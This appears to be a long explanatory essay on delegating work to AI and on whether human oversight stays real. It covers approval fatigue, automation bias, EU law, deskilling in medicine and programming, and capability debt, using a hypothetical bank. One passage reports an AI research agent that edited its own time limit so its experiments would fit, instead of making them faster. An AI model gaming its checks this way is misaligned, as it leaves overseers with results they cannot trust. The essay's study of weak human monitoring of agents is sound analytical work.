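Programmers have delegated more work to AI than most other professionals. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Of these sessions, 25 percent were for writing new code, 26 percent for fixing faulty code, and 17 percent for deploying, configuring and monitoring software. The share for fixing code fell from 33 to 19 percent over the period, while the combined share for data analysis and non-code writing roughly doubled, to about 20 percent. At Anthropic, AI wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged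 into the company's software, according to Live in the Future's *Claude Writes 80% of Anthropic's Code*.

A change is "merged" when it is accepted into the shared code that a product runs on, and sign-off normally happens at this point. In many teams a second programmer must approve the change first, but this is usually the team's own rule, which it can relax or let software carry out. Programmers in most countries need no licence, and if a release fails, customers generally have to seek a remedy under their contract with the company, not from whoever approved the change. Because the company bears the cost of a failure, it has a reason to check changes, but it can choose how to check them.

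*Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the employment study, reports that code changes per engineer at Anthropic rose to 5.1 times their December 2025 level, and that the company deleted or reversed code written by agents no more often than code written by people. This is one sign that checking has kept up there, at least for obvious faults. It is weaker evidence about faults that take years to surface, or about code that works but that no engineer understands.

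In law, delegation has gone furthest with documents. Anthropic's staff process more contracts per person than before, and the companies in the MIT study used AI for legal research. Lawyers have also begun to use coding agents, and legal occupations are among the fastest-growing groups outside software in the Claude Code data. In one example from the data, a lawyer builds a script to flag missing clauses across a folder of contracts. She decides which clauses matter, then reviews the contracts that the script flags. If the script fails to flag a contract with a missing clause, she may never open it, so the script has a degree of agenda control.

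The rules on sign-off are much stricter for court filings than for software. Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign each filing for a client. By signing, the lawyer certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that the legal arguments have a proper basis, no matter who or what wrote the draft. In *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and then stood by the citations when questioned.

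Liability of this kind keeps formal authority with a person and gives that person a good reason to check the work, but it does not guarantee effective control. The lawyers in *Mata* had full authority over their brief, yet the software determined which cases the brief cited. Counting signatures would therefore show no change in the legal profession, however much of the work AI did. The count would be even less useful in software development, where far fewer signatures are required.

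### What AI is authorised to decide

Anthropic's coding study comes closest to measuring who decides. For each session, a Claude model read the transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished) and 20 percent of the execution decisions (such as which files to change and what code to write).

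This looks like a sensible division of labour, like a shop owner who sets targets and lets her managers choose the window displays. It also fits with the number of actions Claude took per prompt, which was about eight when the user kept most of the execution decisions and about 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions.

But the percentages count all decisions equally. If a user makes seven minor planning decisions and Claude makes three that shape the whole product, the user is still credited with 70 percent. A user who picks one of three approaches Claude suggested may well get credit for that decision, although Claude drew up the list. The data also do not show who had the right to make each decision. The user could presumably have overruled most of Claude's choices, but a transcript does not always show whether she noticed them.

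The study also leaves out non-interactive use, where software calls Claude without a person taking part. Anthropic describes this as a substantial share of activity, and authority matters most there because nobody is present to object. Automated trading and market operations, which includes monitoring positions and proposing specific investments, was among the API uses that at least doubled their share between November 2025 and February 2026. The category does not separate firms where a trader must approve each proposal from firms, if any exist, where the software places the order itself.

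To fill this gap, firms would have to report what their AI systems may do without a person's approval, up to what amount, and who can change those limits. The bank already knows its own limits, but adoption statistics do not include them. The OECD would count a bank whose staff use AI to tidy up their emails the same way as a bank whose AI agent approves every loan, as one firm using AI.

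## Whether the person who approves still decides

The usual defence of delegation is that a person approves every important step. When OpenAI gave ChatGPT an "agent mode" in 2025, it told users "you're always in control", because the agent asks permission before consequential actions and the user can stop it at any time. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) treats this line as typical of the industry. The bank could make the same promise about stage two, since an officer must approve each loan before it goes out.

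The officer's approval counts as a decision only if she has time to read the file, information about how the software reached its recommendation, and enough competence to judge a credit risk. She also has to be paying attention and be free to refuse. Passi and Singh, who observed a computational biology lab that tests AI agents, list similar requirements: knowledge, observation, control and timely intervention. They argue that builders concentrate on intervention, supplying pause buttons and approval prompts that are little use to someone who can't tell what the agent has done.

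In 2024, the company Sakana AI built an agent to automate scientific research. When its experiments ran past a time limit, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Anyone who read only the finished results could have missed this. At the bank, an agent that couldn't find a tax return might estimate the firm's income from its bank statements, and the credit report would look as complete as if the agent had found the return.

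Even if the officer is formally free to refuse, she may not have time to. If she has to write an explanation when she departs from the ranking, but not when she follows it, each refusal takes an extra ten minutes. She still takes the blame if an approved loan goes bad. Passi and Singh borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for people in this position, who are better placed to absorb blame than to prevent harm.

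### The arithmetic of 400 loans

An officer who reviews 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each if she takes no breaks. At 800 she has 36 seconds. Suppose 1 percent of the recommendations are wrong and she catches half of those. At 400 a day, two bad recommendations pass each day, or about 500 in a working year. At 800 a day and the same catch rate, four would pass each day. But she would probably catch a smaller share in half the time, and if she caught only a quarter, six would pass.

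She will also overturn some recommendations that were right. If she does this to 2 percent of the 396 sound ones, she introduces about eight errors a day while correcting two. Her review could still save the bank money. If each bad loan she stops would have cost the bank $50,000 and each good customer she turns away costs it $3,000, she saves $100,000 a day and loses $24,000. But four out of five of her objections are mistaken, and a manager who counted only the mistaken ones might tell her to object less.

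At 72 seconds a file, she meets an error about once every two hours. If better software cut the error rate to 0.1 percent, she would meet one every two and a half working days. Careful reading would turn up an error a tenth as often, so she would get less practice at recognising errors and would get used to approval being the right answer. People miss rare things even when no machine is advising them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, found that people missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when one in a hundred did.

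Customers may still be better off. If the software's error rate is 0.1 percent and the officer catches only a quarter of the errors, an average of 0.3 bad recommendations pass each day, down from two. Meanwhile, the officer's corrections fall from two a day to one every ten days. The bank could cite its falling error rate as proof that human review works, even though nearly all the improvement came from the software.

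### Experiments on following AI advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite contrary evidence. A loan officer shows this bias if she sees an unpaid tax bill in a firm's file but still approves the loan because the software ranked the firm highly.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, study a related habit they call "cognitive surrender", in which a person adopts an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves. They used seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

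In their first experiment, 121 participants worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly set the chatbot to give, at random, either the right answer to a puzzle or the tempting wrong one. Participants consulted it on a little over half the puzzles, and when they did, they followed its right answers 93 percent of the time and its wrong ones 80 percent. People working alone solved 46 percent of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71 percent when it was set to be right and 32 percent when it was set to be wrong, a large gap by the usual standards (Cohen's h of 0.81). People with the chatbot were also more confident than those working alone (77 out of 100, compared with 65), although about half of its answers were wrong.

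The 80 percent figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were ones people tend to give anyway, and participants without a chatbot got more than half the puzzles wrong. The drop in accuracy from 46 to 32 percent is a better measure of the harm, and it covers all the puzzles, including those on which nobody opened the chat.

Money and feedback helped people reject wrong advice. In a third experiment, with 450 people online, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected wrong advice 42 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the others. But they still solved only 46 percent of the puzzles on which the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64 percent when they had no chatbot. A loan officer is in a worse position, since she may not find out for years which of her approvals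 were mistakes.

Wrong suggestions can also mislead professionals, who have more reason to be careful than people solving puzzles in a psychology experiment. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions they were told came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists graded about 82 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. The least experienced graded about 80 percent correctly when it was right and 20 percent when it was wrong.

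Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a much larger test of the approval prompts in Claude Code, with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a session, the researchers replaced one routine permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated check, blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

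The testers caught six commands that the automated check had allowed, while 110 got past both. Adding human approval to the automated check would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. Anthropic ran this study in support of a product change, and the testers worked in a test environment, where mistakes could not damage their own projects. People guarding their own code might check more carefully. Still, the decline over a session is what one would expect when errors are rare, and it took only about fifty prompts.

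### When people reject good advice

People sometimes trust machines too little as well as too much, which makes automation bias harder to correct. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight relative to their own judgement, so access to the predictions did not consistently improve their diagnoses. They conclude that, unless someone can correct such mistakes, it is usually better to assign a case to the radiologist or the software alone than to both together.

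The studies are compatible if people often can't tell good advice from bad. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, participants who had unlimited time and opened the chat followed its answers 80 percent of the time when they were right and 75 percent when they were wrong. With 30 seconds per puzzle, the rates were 67 and 72 percent, although the change in the gap between the two rates was not statistically significant.

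A high override rate therefore doesn't prove that an officer is checking carefully. An officer who rejects 20 percent of recommendations at random looks independent, but she only adds errors. The bank would need to know how much more often she rejects bad recommendations than good ones. Incentives and feedback widened this gap in the third experiment, where participants who got both rejected more of the wrong advice and followed more of the right advice.

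### What users approve in practice

Outside the laboratory, Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most of the prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so approving nearly all of them could be correct. But when Claude presents a plan for the whole task, users reject it 39 percent of the time, so they are evidently willing to say no. Judging a plan depends on knowing what they want, which they know better than Claude does, while a permission prompt may concern one technical command out of hundreds. The bank might therefore get more from its officers by asking them each week which kinds of firm to lend to than by asking them 400 times a day to confirm a ranking.

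Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that experienced users of Claude Code approve its actions automatically more often than new users do, but also interrupt it more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and the share passes 40 percent by 750 sessions. New users interrupt 5 percent of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), while experienced users interrupt about 9 percent. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong.

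That reading is plausible, but an experienced user still lets about 91 percent of turns run to the end. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* emphasizes that experienced users grant much more freedom without intervening much more often. Interruptions are also an imperfect sign of supervision. In 32 percent of them, users corrected Claude or supplied missing technical context, but in 17 percent they stepped in because Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. Judging whether interrupting 9 percent of turns is enough would require knowing how many of the uninterrupted turns contained a mistake worth stopping.

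Anthropic also sampled nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude. About 73 percent appeared to have a person involved in some way. The share fell from 87 percent for the simplest tasks to 67 percent for the most complex, so people appeared to be least involved where agents had the most to decide. A Claude model made these classifications, and it had no access to any later review in customers' own systems.

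In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans. Judging by the experiment, users will be safer from destructive commands. But they no longer approve each action unless they change the setting, and Anthropic now largely determines which actions count as safe or risky, although users and their employers can add their own rules.

### Decisions in private life

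Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a partner may have nobody to notice a bad decision, whereas office workers and programmers have colleagues who might. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that such conversations weaken people's control over their own lives. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Deferring to someone else or losing a skill, such as navigating by the stars, does not count by itself.

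A transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, so the study mostly measures the potential for disempowerment. There is reality distortion potential when, for example, the assistant confirms a user's delusion. There is value judgement distortion potential when the user leaves moral verdicts to the assistant, and action distortion potential when the user hands over value-laden decisions, for example by asking for the exact words of a break-up message and saying they will send them.

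Sharma and colleagues had Claude models rate 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe potential for reality distortion, the most common severe rating, appeared in 0.076 percent of them, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1 percent of those on software development.

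Evidence of actual harm was rarer. Users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief in 0.048 percent of conversations and to have acted against their values in 0.018 percent. Some sent a message the assistant had drafted and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because users who regret a decision may not return to the chat to say so. The study covers one company's product and looks at each conversation separately, and its classifiers make mistakes. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the study could not establish why.

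In that sample, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. The thumbs-up rate was also above average when users had taken on a false belief, but well below average when they had evidently acted against their own values. Approval at the time is thus poor evidence that a person has kept control. The study can't show whether the same is true at the bank, because it covered consumer conversations and excluded purely technical ones. An officer who silently accepted 400 rankings would not appear in it.

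### Whether agents wear down their overseers

The human weakness described so far may depend partly on design. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that agents as companies now build them make it worse. (Passi also co-wrote *The Oversight Fallacy*, so the two works are not independent.) In the paper's account, the user has to do her own work while also approving actions, judging whether they are safe and keeping track of a plan that changes as the agent works. The agent produces plans, reasoning and results faster than she can read them. She gets tired of approving and relies on shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests. Because she does less of the work herself, she may also lose some of the skill she needs to judge it.

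The argument ends with a possible feedback loop. Developers use human approval to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, even if no developer intends it. Such output makes careless approval even more likely.

The evidence for the loop is weaker than the evidence for fatigue. The higher ratings for disempowering conversations fit the theory. But in one test, Sharma and colleagues selected responses with a model that Anthropic had trained to predict human preferences, and the share of disempowering responses neither rose nor fell substantially.

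Mitchell and colleagues anticipate the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is supposed to authorise while a plan is under way. Experienced Claude Code users have adapted to some extent, by interrupting more often and approving less often. They could do this partly because they understand code, which someone who starts out with an agent may never learn to do.

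Their remedies are for both the companies that build agents and the organisations that use them. A builder can make the user record her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation, or group related actions so she can judge them together. An employer can rotate staff between assisted and unassisted work, enforce breaks, drop targets that reward speed, and make sure that whoever approves a decision does not profit from it. The bank, for instance, should not pay its officers by the number of loans they approve.

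Employers can also plant known errors. Suppose the bank adds five faulty recommendations a day to the officer's queue of 400 files. After 20 working days she has seen 100 of them, and if she has stopped 50, her true catch rate is probably between 40 and 60 percent. The bank can't estimate this rate from real errors because it doesn't know how many she missed. The planted files also more than double the number of errors she sees, which may help keep her alert. However, officers might learn to recognise them, and Mitchell and colleagues concede that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance that managers could use for other purposes.

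They list these measures but do not test them as a package. The best support for any of them here comes from Shaw and Nave's third experiment, in which incentives and feedback roughly doubled how often participants rejected wrong advice. Some of the measures would also take far longer than the 72 seconds an officer has for each applicant. She can't write down her own view of 400 applicants a day, so the bank would have to hire more officers or show each of them fewer files.

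### Supervising without checking every case

It may be a mistake to ask loan officers to check every loan. Anthropic argues that people can oversee AI effectively without approving every action, as long as they are in a position to intervene when it matters. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* adds that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability.

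Suppose the officer reads 40 of the 400 files, chosen at random, for 12 minutes each, and catches 90 percent of the errors in them. On average, her sample contains 0.4 of the day's four errors, so more than 3.6 pass, compared with two when she skimmed everything. But she learns much more about the software. If an update raised its error rate from 1 to 5 percent, she would find about nine errors in a week instead of about two, and would know that something had changed.

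Alarms can catch more individual errors than random checks. If the bank could flag 40 files that contained 70 percent of the errors, the officer would catch about 2.5 of the four, and only 1.5 would pass. But software that is wrong about a type of firm but rates its confidence as high will not flag that firm, and if the officer reads only flagged files, the software determines which files she sees. A sensible bank would have her read, say, 30 flagged files and ten random ones.

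These methods work best when people can undo mistakes. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of agent actions in its sample were irreversible, and in programming a user can usually restore the earlier version of a file. But the bank can't easily recover money that a failing firm has spent, and if the software wrongly refuses a baker a loan in March, she may have closed her bakery by the time someone samples her file in June. A limit on loan size caps the loss from each mistake, but the total loss can still be large if the software repeats the mistake 5,000 times.

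There is a strong case for using sampling, limits and alarms to control the bank's lending as a whole. The shop owner similarly reviews her managers' results without approving each choice. These controls are also more honest than 400 hurried approvals, because nobody pretends that an officer considered each loan. But the software then decides whether a baker gets the loan, and she may reasonably want a person to look at her case.

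### What European law asks of the approver

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include most software for assessing the creditworthiness of individuals. Under Article 14, the provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which is named in the article. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

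These rules cover most of the conditions for a real decision, but they set no minimum time per case, so an officer who knows all about automation bias can still have only 72 seconds for each one. Mitchell and colleagues point out that governance rules describe what overseers must be able to do but hardly address whether they can realistically do it at each decision.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

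Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

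A bank could try to get around the word "solely" by having an officer click "approve" and saying that a human had decided. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied a score predicting whether she would repay. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. According to the German court that had referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges reasoned that borrowers would lose protection if only the bank's final step counted, because the bank often could not explain how SCHUFA had reached the score.

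The court considered what happens in practice, not just who signs, which makes its ruling the closest thing in law to the distinction between formal authority and effective control. If an outside company ran the bank's ranking software and officers nearly always followed it, the ranking could itself count as the decision. However, the court gave no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, and its ruling concerned a score that one company passes to another. If the bank ran the software itself, the question would be whether the officer had a real part in the decision. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, the officer's involvement must be more than a token gesture, and the officer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

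Both laws protect individuals, not companies. A baker who trades under her own name could invoke Article 22 if software refused her a loan, but she generally could not if she ran the bakery through a limited company. Much of the bank's small-business lending may therefore fall outside both laws.

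## What happens to human skill when AI does the work

Sampling, alarms and loan limits help the bank little unless someone there can tell a good loan from a bad one. Its officers learned to do this by judging loans, and software now does most of the judging. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the same problem in factories and aircraft. Designers automate a process because they think the human operator is unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These usually include taking over when the automatic system fails. Something has usually gone wrong with the process by then, so the operator needs more skill than usual but has had less practice.

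An experienced operator changes a plant's output smoothly, while a beginner overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. Bainbridge argued that an expert who has spent years watching a screen may control the plant like a beginner, and may then be unable to tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from her own corrections. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

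If the bank's software settled 380 of the day's 400 applications and sent the 20 most unusual to an officer, she would see only hard cases. She might manage well at first because she remembers thousands of ordinary firms to compare them with, but her successor would not have that experience.

Experts can lose a skill through disuse, novices may never acquire it, and an organisation can lose the people who know how the work was done, even if they all keep their skills until they retire. Deskilling means losing an ability, or failing to acquire it, because a machine does the work. Medical writers often use the word only for experts and call the novice's case "never-skilling", a distinction that *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* traces to Berzin and Topol.

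### Experts who stop practising

The best-known evidence on experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The software was on some days and off on others, so the study compares unassisted examinations from the three months before it arrived with those from the three months after.

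The 19 endoscopists had an average of almost 28 years' experience. Before they began using the AI software, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations. After they began using it, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of the 648 examinations they did without it, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This was an observational study, so other changes that winter could have contributed to the fall in the detection rate. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the chance of finding an adenoma, and more of them were men, which raises it. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the fall, but the study could not fully adjust for the reason for the examination, which was unknown for 37 percent of patients. Poland also suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from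 their waiting lists. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, suggests that this extra work may explain the lower detection rate.

The centre with the highest initial detection rate had the largest fall, from 39.7 to 27.6 percent, as one would expect if that initial rate had been unusually high by chance. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could have affected detection considerably.

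Another figure in the study is also hard to explain by lost skill alone. With the software switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, a lower rate than before the software was introduced, although the difference could be due to chance. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which such software raised detection from 36.7 to 44.7 percent. Either the Polish doctors were searching less well even with help, or that winter's patients had fewer adenomas.

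Even if the software did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any ability. Three months is a short time to forget a skill practised for decades, and Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI may become less motivated and less focused when it is off. A doctor could probably recover from a lapse in attention faster than from a lost skill.

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before the AI period, 26.7 percent during it and 27.2 percent after it. The seven less experienced doctors did so in 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 percent. After adjusting for differences between patients,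 the researchers found no significant difference in either group's detection rate between the periods before and after AI.

Pedersen and colleagues think the Polish effect may be temporary, since the doctors there were still using AI on other days. But their trial was too small to rule out a substantial loss. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors may also have improved during the roughly 17 months between the first and last phases, which could have hidden some harm.

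Okumura and colleagues followed 53 endoscopists for three years. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), those with high detection rates kept improving at examinations without AI, while the others showed no significant change. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, from Poland. The evidence that AI erodes expert skill in medicine therefore remains weak.

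Patients may also benefit while the software is running. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes a study of over 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' facilities, in which AI raised adenoma detection whatever the endoscopist's skill. A hospital that could rely on having the software every day might reasonably accept some loss of unassisted skill.

### Novices who never learn

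The evidence on novices is stronger because researchers can decide at random who learns with AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks using Trio, a code library none of them had used. Half had a chatbot that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The chatbot group did not finish the tasks significantly faster, and it scored about four points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap the paper gives as 17 percent. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, probably because the programmers without a chatbot had run into more errors and had to fix them alone.

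Shen and Tamkin then watched recordings of the sessions and grouped the chatbot users by how they had used it.

| Use of the chatbot | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it check or fix their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
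| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The group with the highest average score, just two people, let the chatbot write their code, much as the full delegators did, but took about four and a half minutes longer and asked it questions until they understood the result. However, participants chose their own approach, so more skilled or curious programmers may have asked more questions and might have scored well anyway. The groups were also tiny, and because the quiz came straight after the tasks, it is unclear whether the gap would have lasted.

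Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran a much larger experiment with nearly a thousand high school students. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that it took place in about fifty classrooms at a school in Turkey, over four 90-minute mathematics sessions. Some students practised with a tool like ordinary ChatGPT, some with a version designed as a tutor, and some without AI. The ordinary version raised practice grades by 48 percent and the tutor by 127 percent. When the researchers took the tools away, students who had used the ordinary version scored 17 percent lower than those who had practised without AI.

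The tutor largely prevented this harm. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* explains that the tutor gave hints without revealing the answer. Its users earned far higher practice grades than students who had practised alone, but did no better on the test. The bank could similarly misjudge trainees' skill if it promoted them based on credit reports they had written with AI.

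AI can also teach. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people. Those who got mathematics help written by ChatGPT improved by 17 percent, while those who got no help improved by less than 2 percent. Gains from help written by human tutors did not differ significantly from gains from ChatGPT's help. Across these experiments, AI did little or no harm when learners still had to work something out themselves, such as the answer to a problem or why a piece of code worked.

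These experiments were all short, and none followed people into a career. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a "stock-formation gap" in current data, which show people using skills they already have but don't show whether they are forming new ones. For example, experienced Claude Code users interrupt their agents more often than beginners do, but they may well have learned to program before such agents existed.

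### When the training posts disappear

Even an excellent AI tutor will not produce new underwriters if a bank stops hiring trainees. Suppose a bank has 40 senior underwriters, who judge difficult loans and supervise the software, and two of them retire each year. Training takes ten years and half the trainees leave before they finish, so the bank hires four a year to replace the two who retire. Then software takes over drafting credit reports, which used to be the trainees' work, and the bank stops hiring trainees.

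For ten years the bank still has 40 seniors, because the trainees it has already hired keep qualifying. From year 11 the number falls by two a year. If the directors notice at the end of year 12, when 36 are left, and start hiring four juniors a year again in year 13, the first of these will qualify in year 23, when only 16 seniors are left. Two new seniors a year would only replace the two who retire, so the number would stay at 16 for several years unless the bank trained more people than before.

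The bank might instead recruit seniors from its rivals. This works if the rivals have kept training people, but every bank has the same reason to save on trainees and recruit from others. AI might also shorten the training. If training took six years, the first new seniors would arrive in year 19, when the bank still had 24. A bank that needed only 12 senior underwriters because its software had become so reliable would never run short.

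*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) uses the term "capability debt" for what builds up when an organisation maintains its visible output by weakening the skill, review capacity and apprenticeships it needs for reliable work later. In this account, managers see plausible AI output and conclude that they have replaced the ability needed to produce it. They hire fewer people, while the burden of checking AI's work slowly grows and the organisation loses undocumented know-how and trains fewer successors. This can happen without bad faith because the savings appear within the quarter, years before the shortage of experts.

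Rohde calls the paper a conceptual synthesis and does not measure the debt. Most of the evidence comes from software development, and Rohde extends it to other professions by analogy. In a 2025 METR trial, an important part of that evidence, experienced developers took 19 percent longer with AI but believed it had made them faster. Coding agents have improved greatly since then. Rohde also acknowledges that the research cited on falling labour demand does not isolate junior programmers, and wider evidence on young people's employment is mixed.

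The paper's historical example is more persuasive. US federal agencies still run essential systems written in COBOL, an old programming language, and the Government Accountability Office has reported that a shortage of people who know such languages creates risks and raises the cost of replacing the systems. AI did not cause this shortage, but it shows that organisations can let expertise run out while they still depend on it. An organisation could check whether AI is having the same effect by asking, as Rohde suggests, whether the number of people who really understand its systems is rising or falling.

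### Which skills the bank would miss

People have given up many skills without much regret. Few accountants now add up long columns by hand, and Shen and Tamkin note that accounting software let them spend more time on better bookkeeping and tax strategies. Supervising work may require different skills from doing it. Shen and Tamkin expect that programmers will have less need to remember the exact wording of commands but will still have to read code, find faults and understand its principles. An underwriter might similarly stop compiling lists of debts but still need to notice when a list cannot be right.

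But people may learn to supervise work by doing it. Finding faults is one of the skills a supervisor of AI-written code most needs, and the chatbot users fell furthest behind in it. In the mammography experiment, wrong suggestions misled the least experienced radiologists far more than the most experienced. Training designed for supervisors might close such gaps, but the bank would have to test that before it gave up its apprenticeships.

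A skill matters for control if people need it to detect that the AI has failed, or to do the work without it until they can repair or replace it. Loan officers, for example, need to recognise when a baker reports more sales than a shop of that size could make, because software that used the figure would rank her too high and might give no warning. They don't need to be able to add up debts by hand, since any spreadsheet can do that.

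How many people need these skills depends on how long the bank might have to manage without the software. Bainbridge pointed out that nobody has to take over from a system that can be shut down simply and cheaply. The bank could probably stop new lending for two days at little cost. But if its supplier withdrew the software and a replacement took six months, the bank would need enough people to keep lending. At 12 minutes a file, 400 applications a day would occupy ten officers who could judge files unaided.

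To help operators maintain their skills, Bainbridge suggested that they control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. The bank could have each officer work without recommendations one day a month, or just under 5 percent of their working time. This would be a small version of the rotation that Mitchell and colleagues recommend.

The bank could use old loan applications as its simulator. It already knows which of those borrowers repaid, so an officer could learn within minutes, instead of two years, whether she had judged a file well. The old files would not show whether the applicants the bank refused would have repaid. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so Bainbridge advised that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies, not specific responses. She also thought the most successful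 automated systems might need the largest investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to step in. If the bank tested its officers on a comparable set of old files every year, falling scores would reveal a decline in skill while some officers could still teach it.

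## Whether AI replaces human work or raises its value

A bank will pay to maintain its underwriters' skills only if it expects to need underwriters. Economists disagree about how much human work will be worth once AI can do most of it. AI is a substitute for human work when more AI lowers demand for that work, and a complement when more AI raises demand. The same software can be both. For example, a program that drafts credit reports may replace the trainee who used to write them and make the senior underwriter who reads them more valuable.

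### Jobs as bundles of tasks

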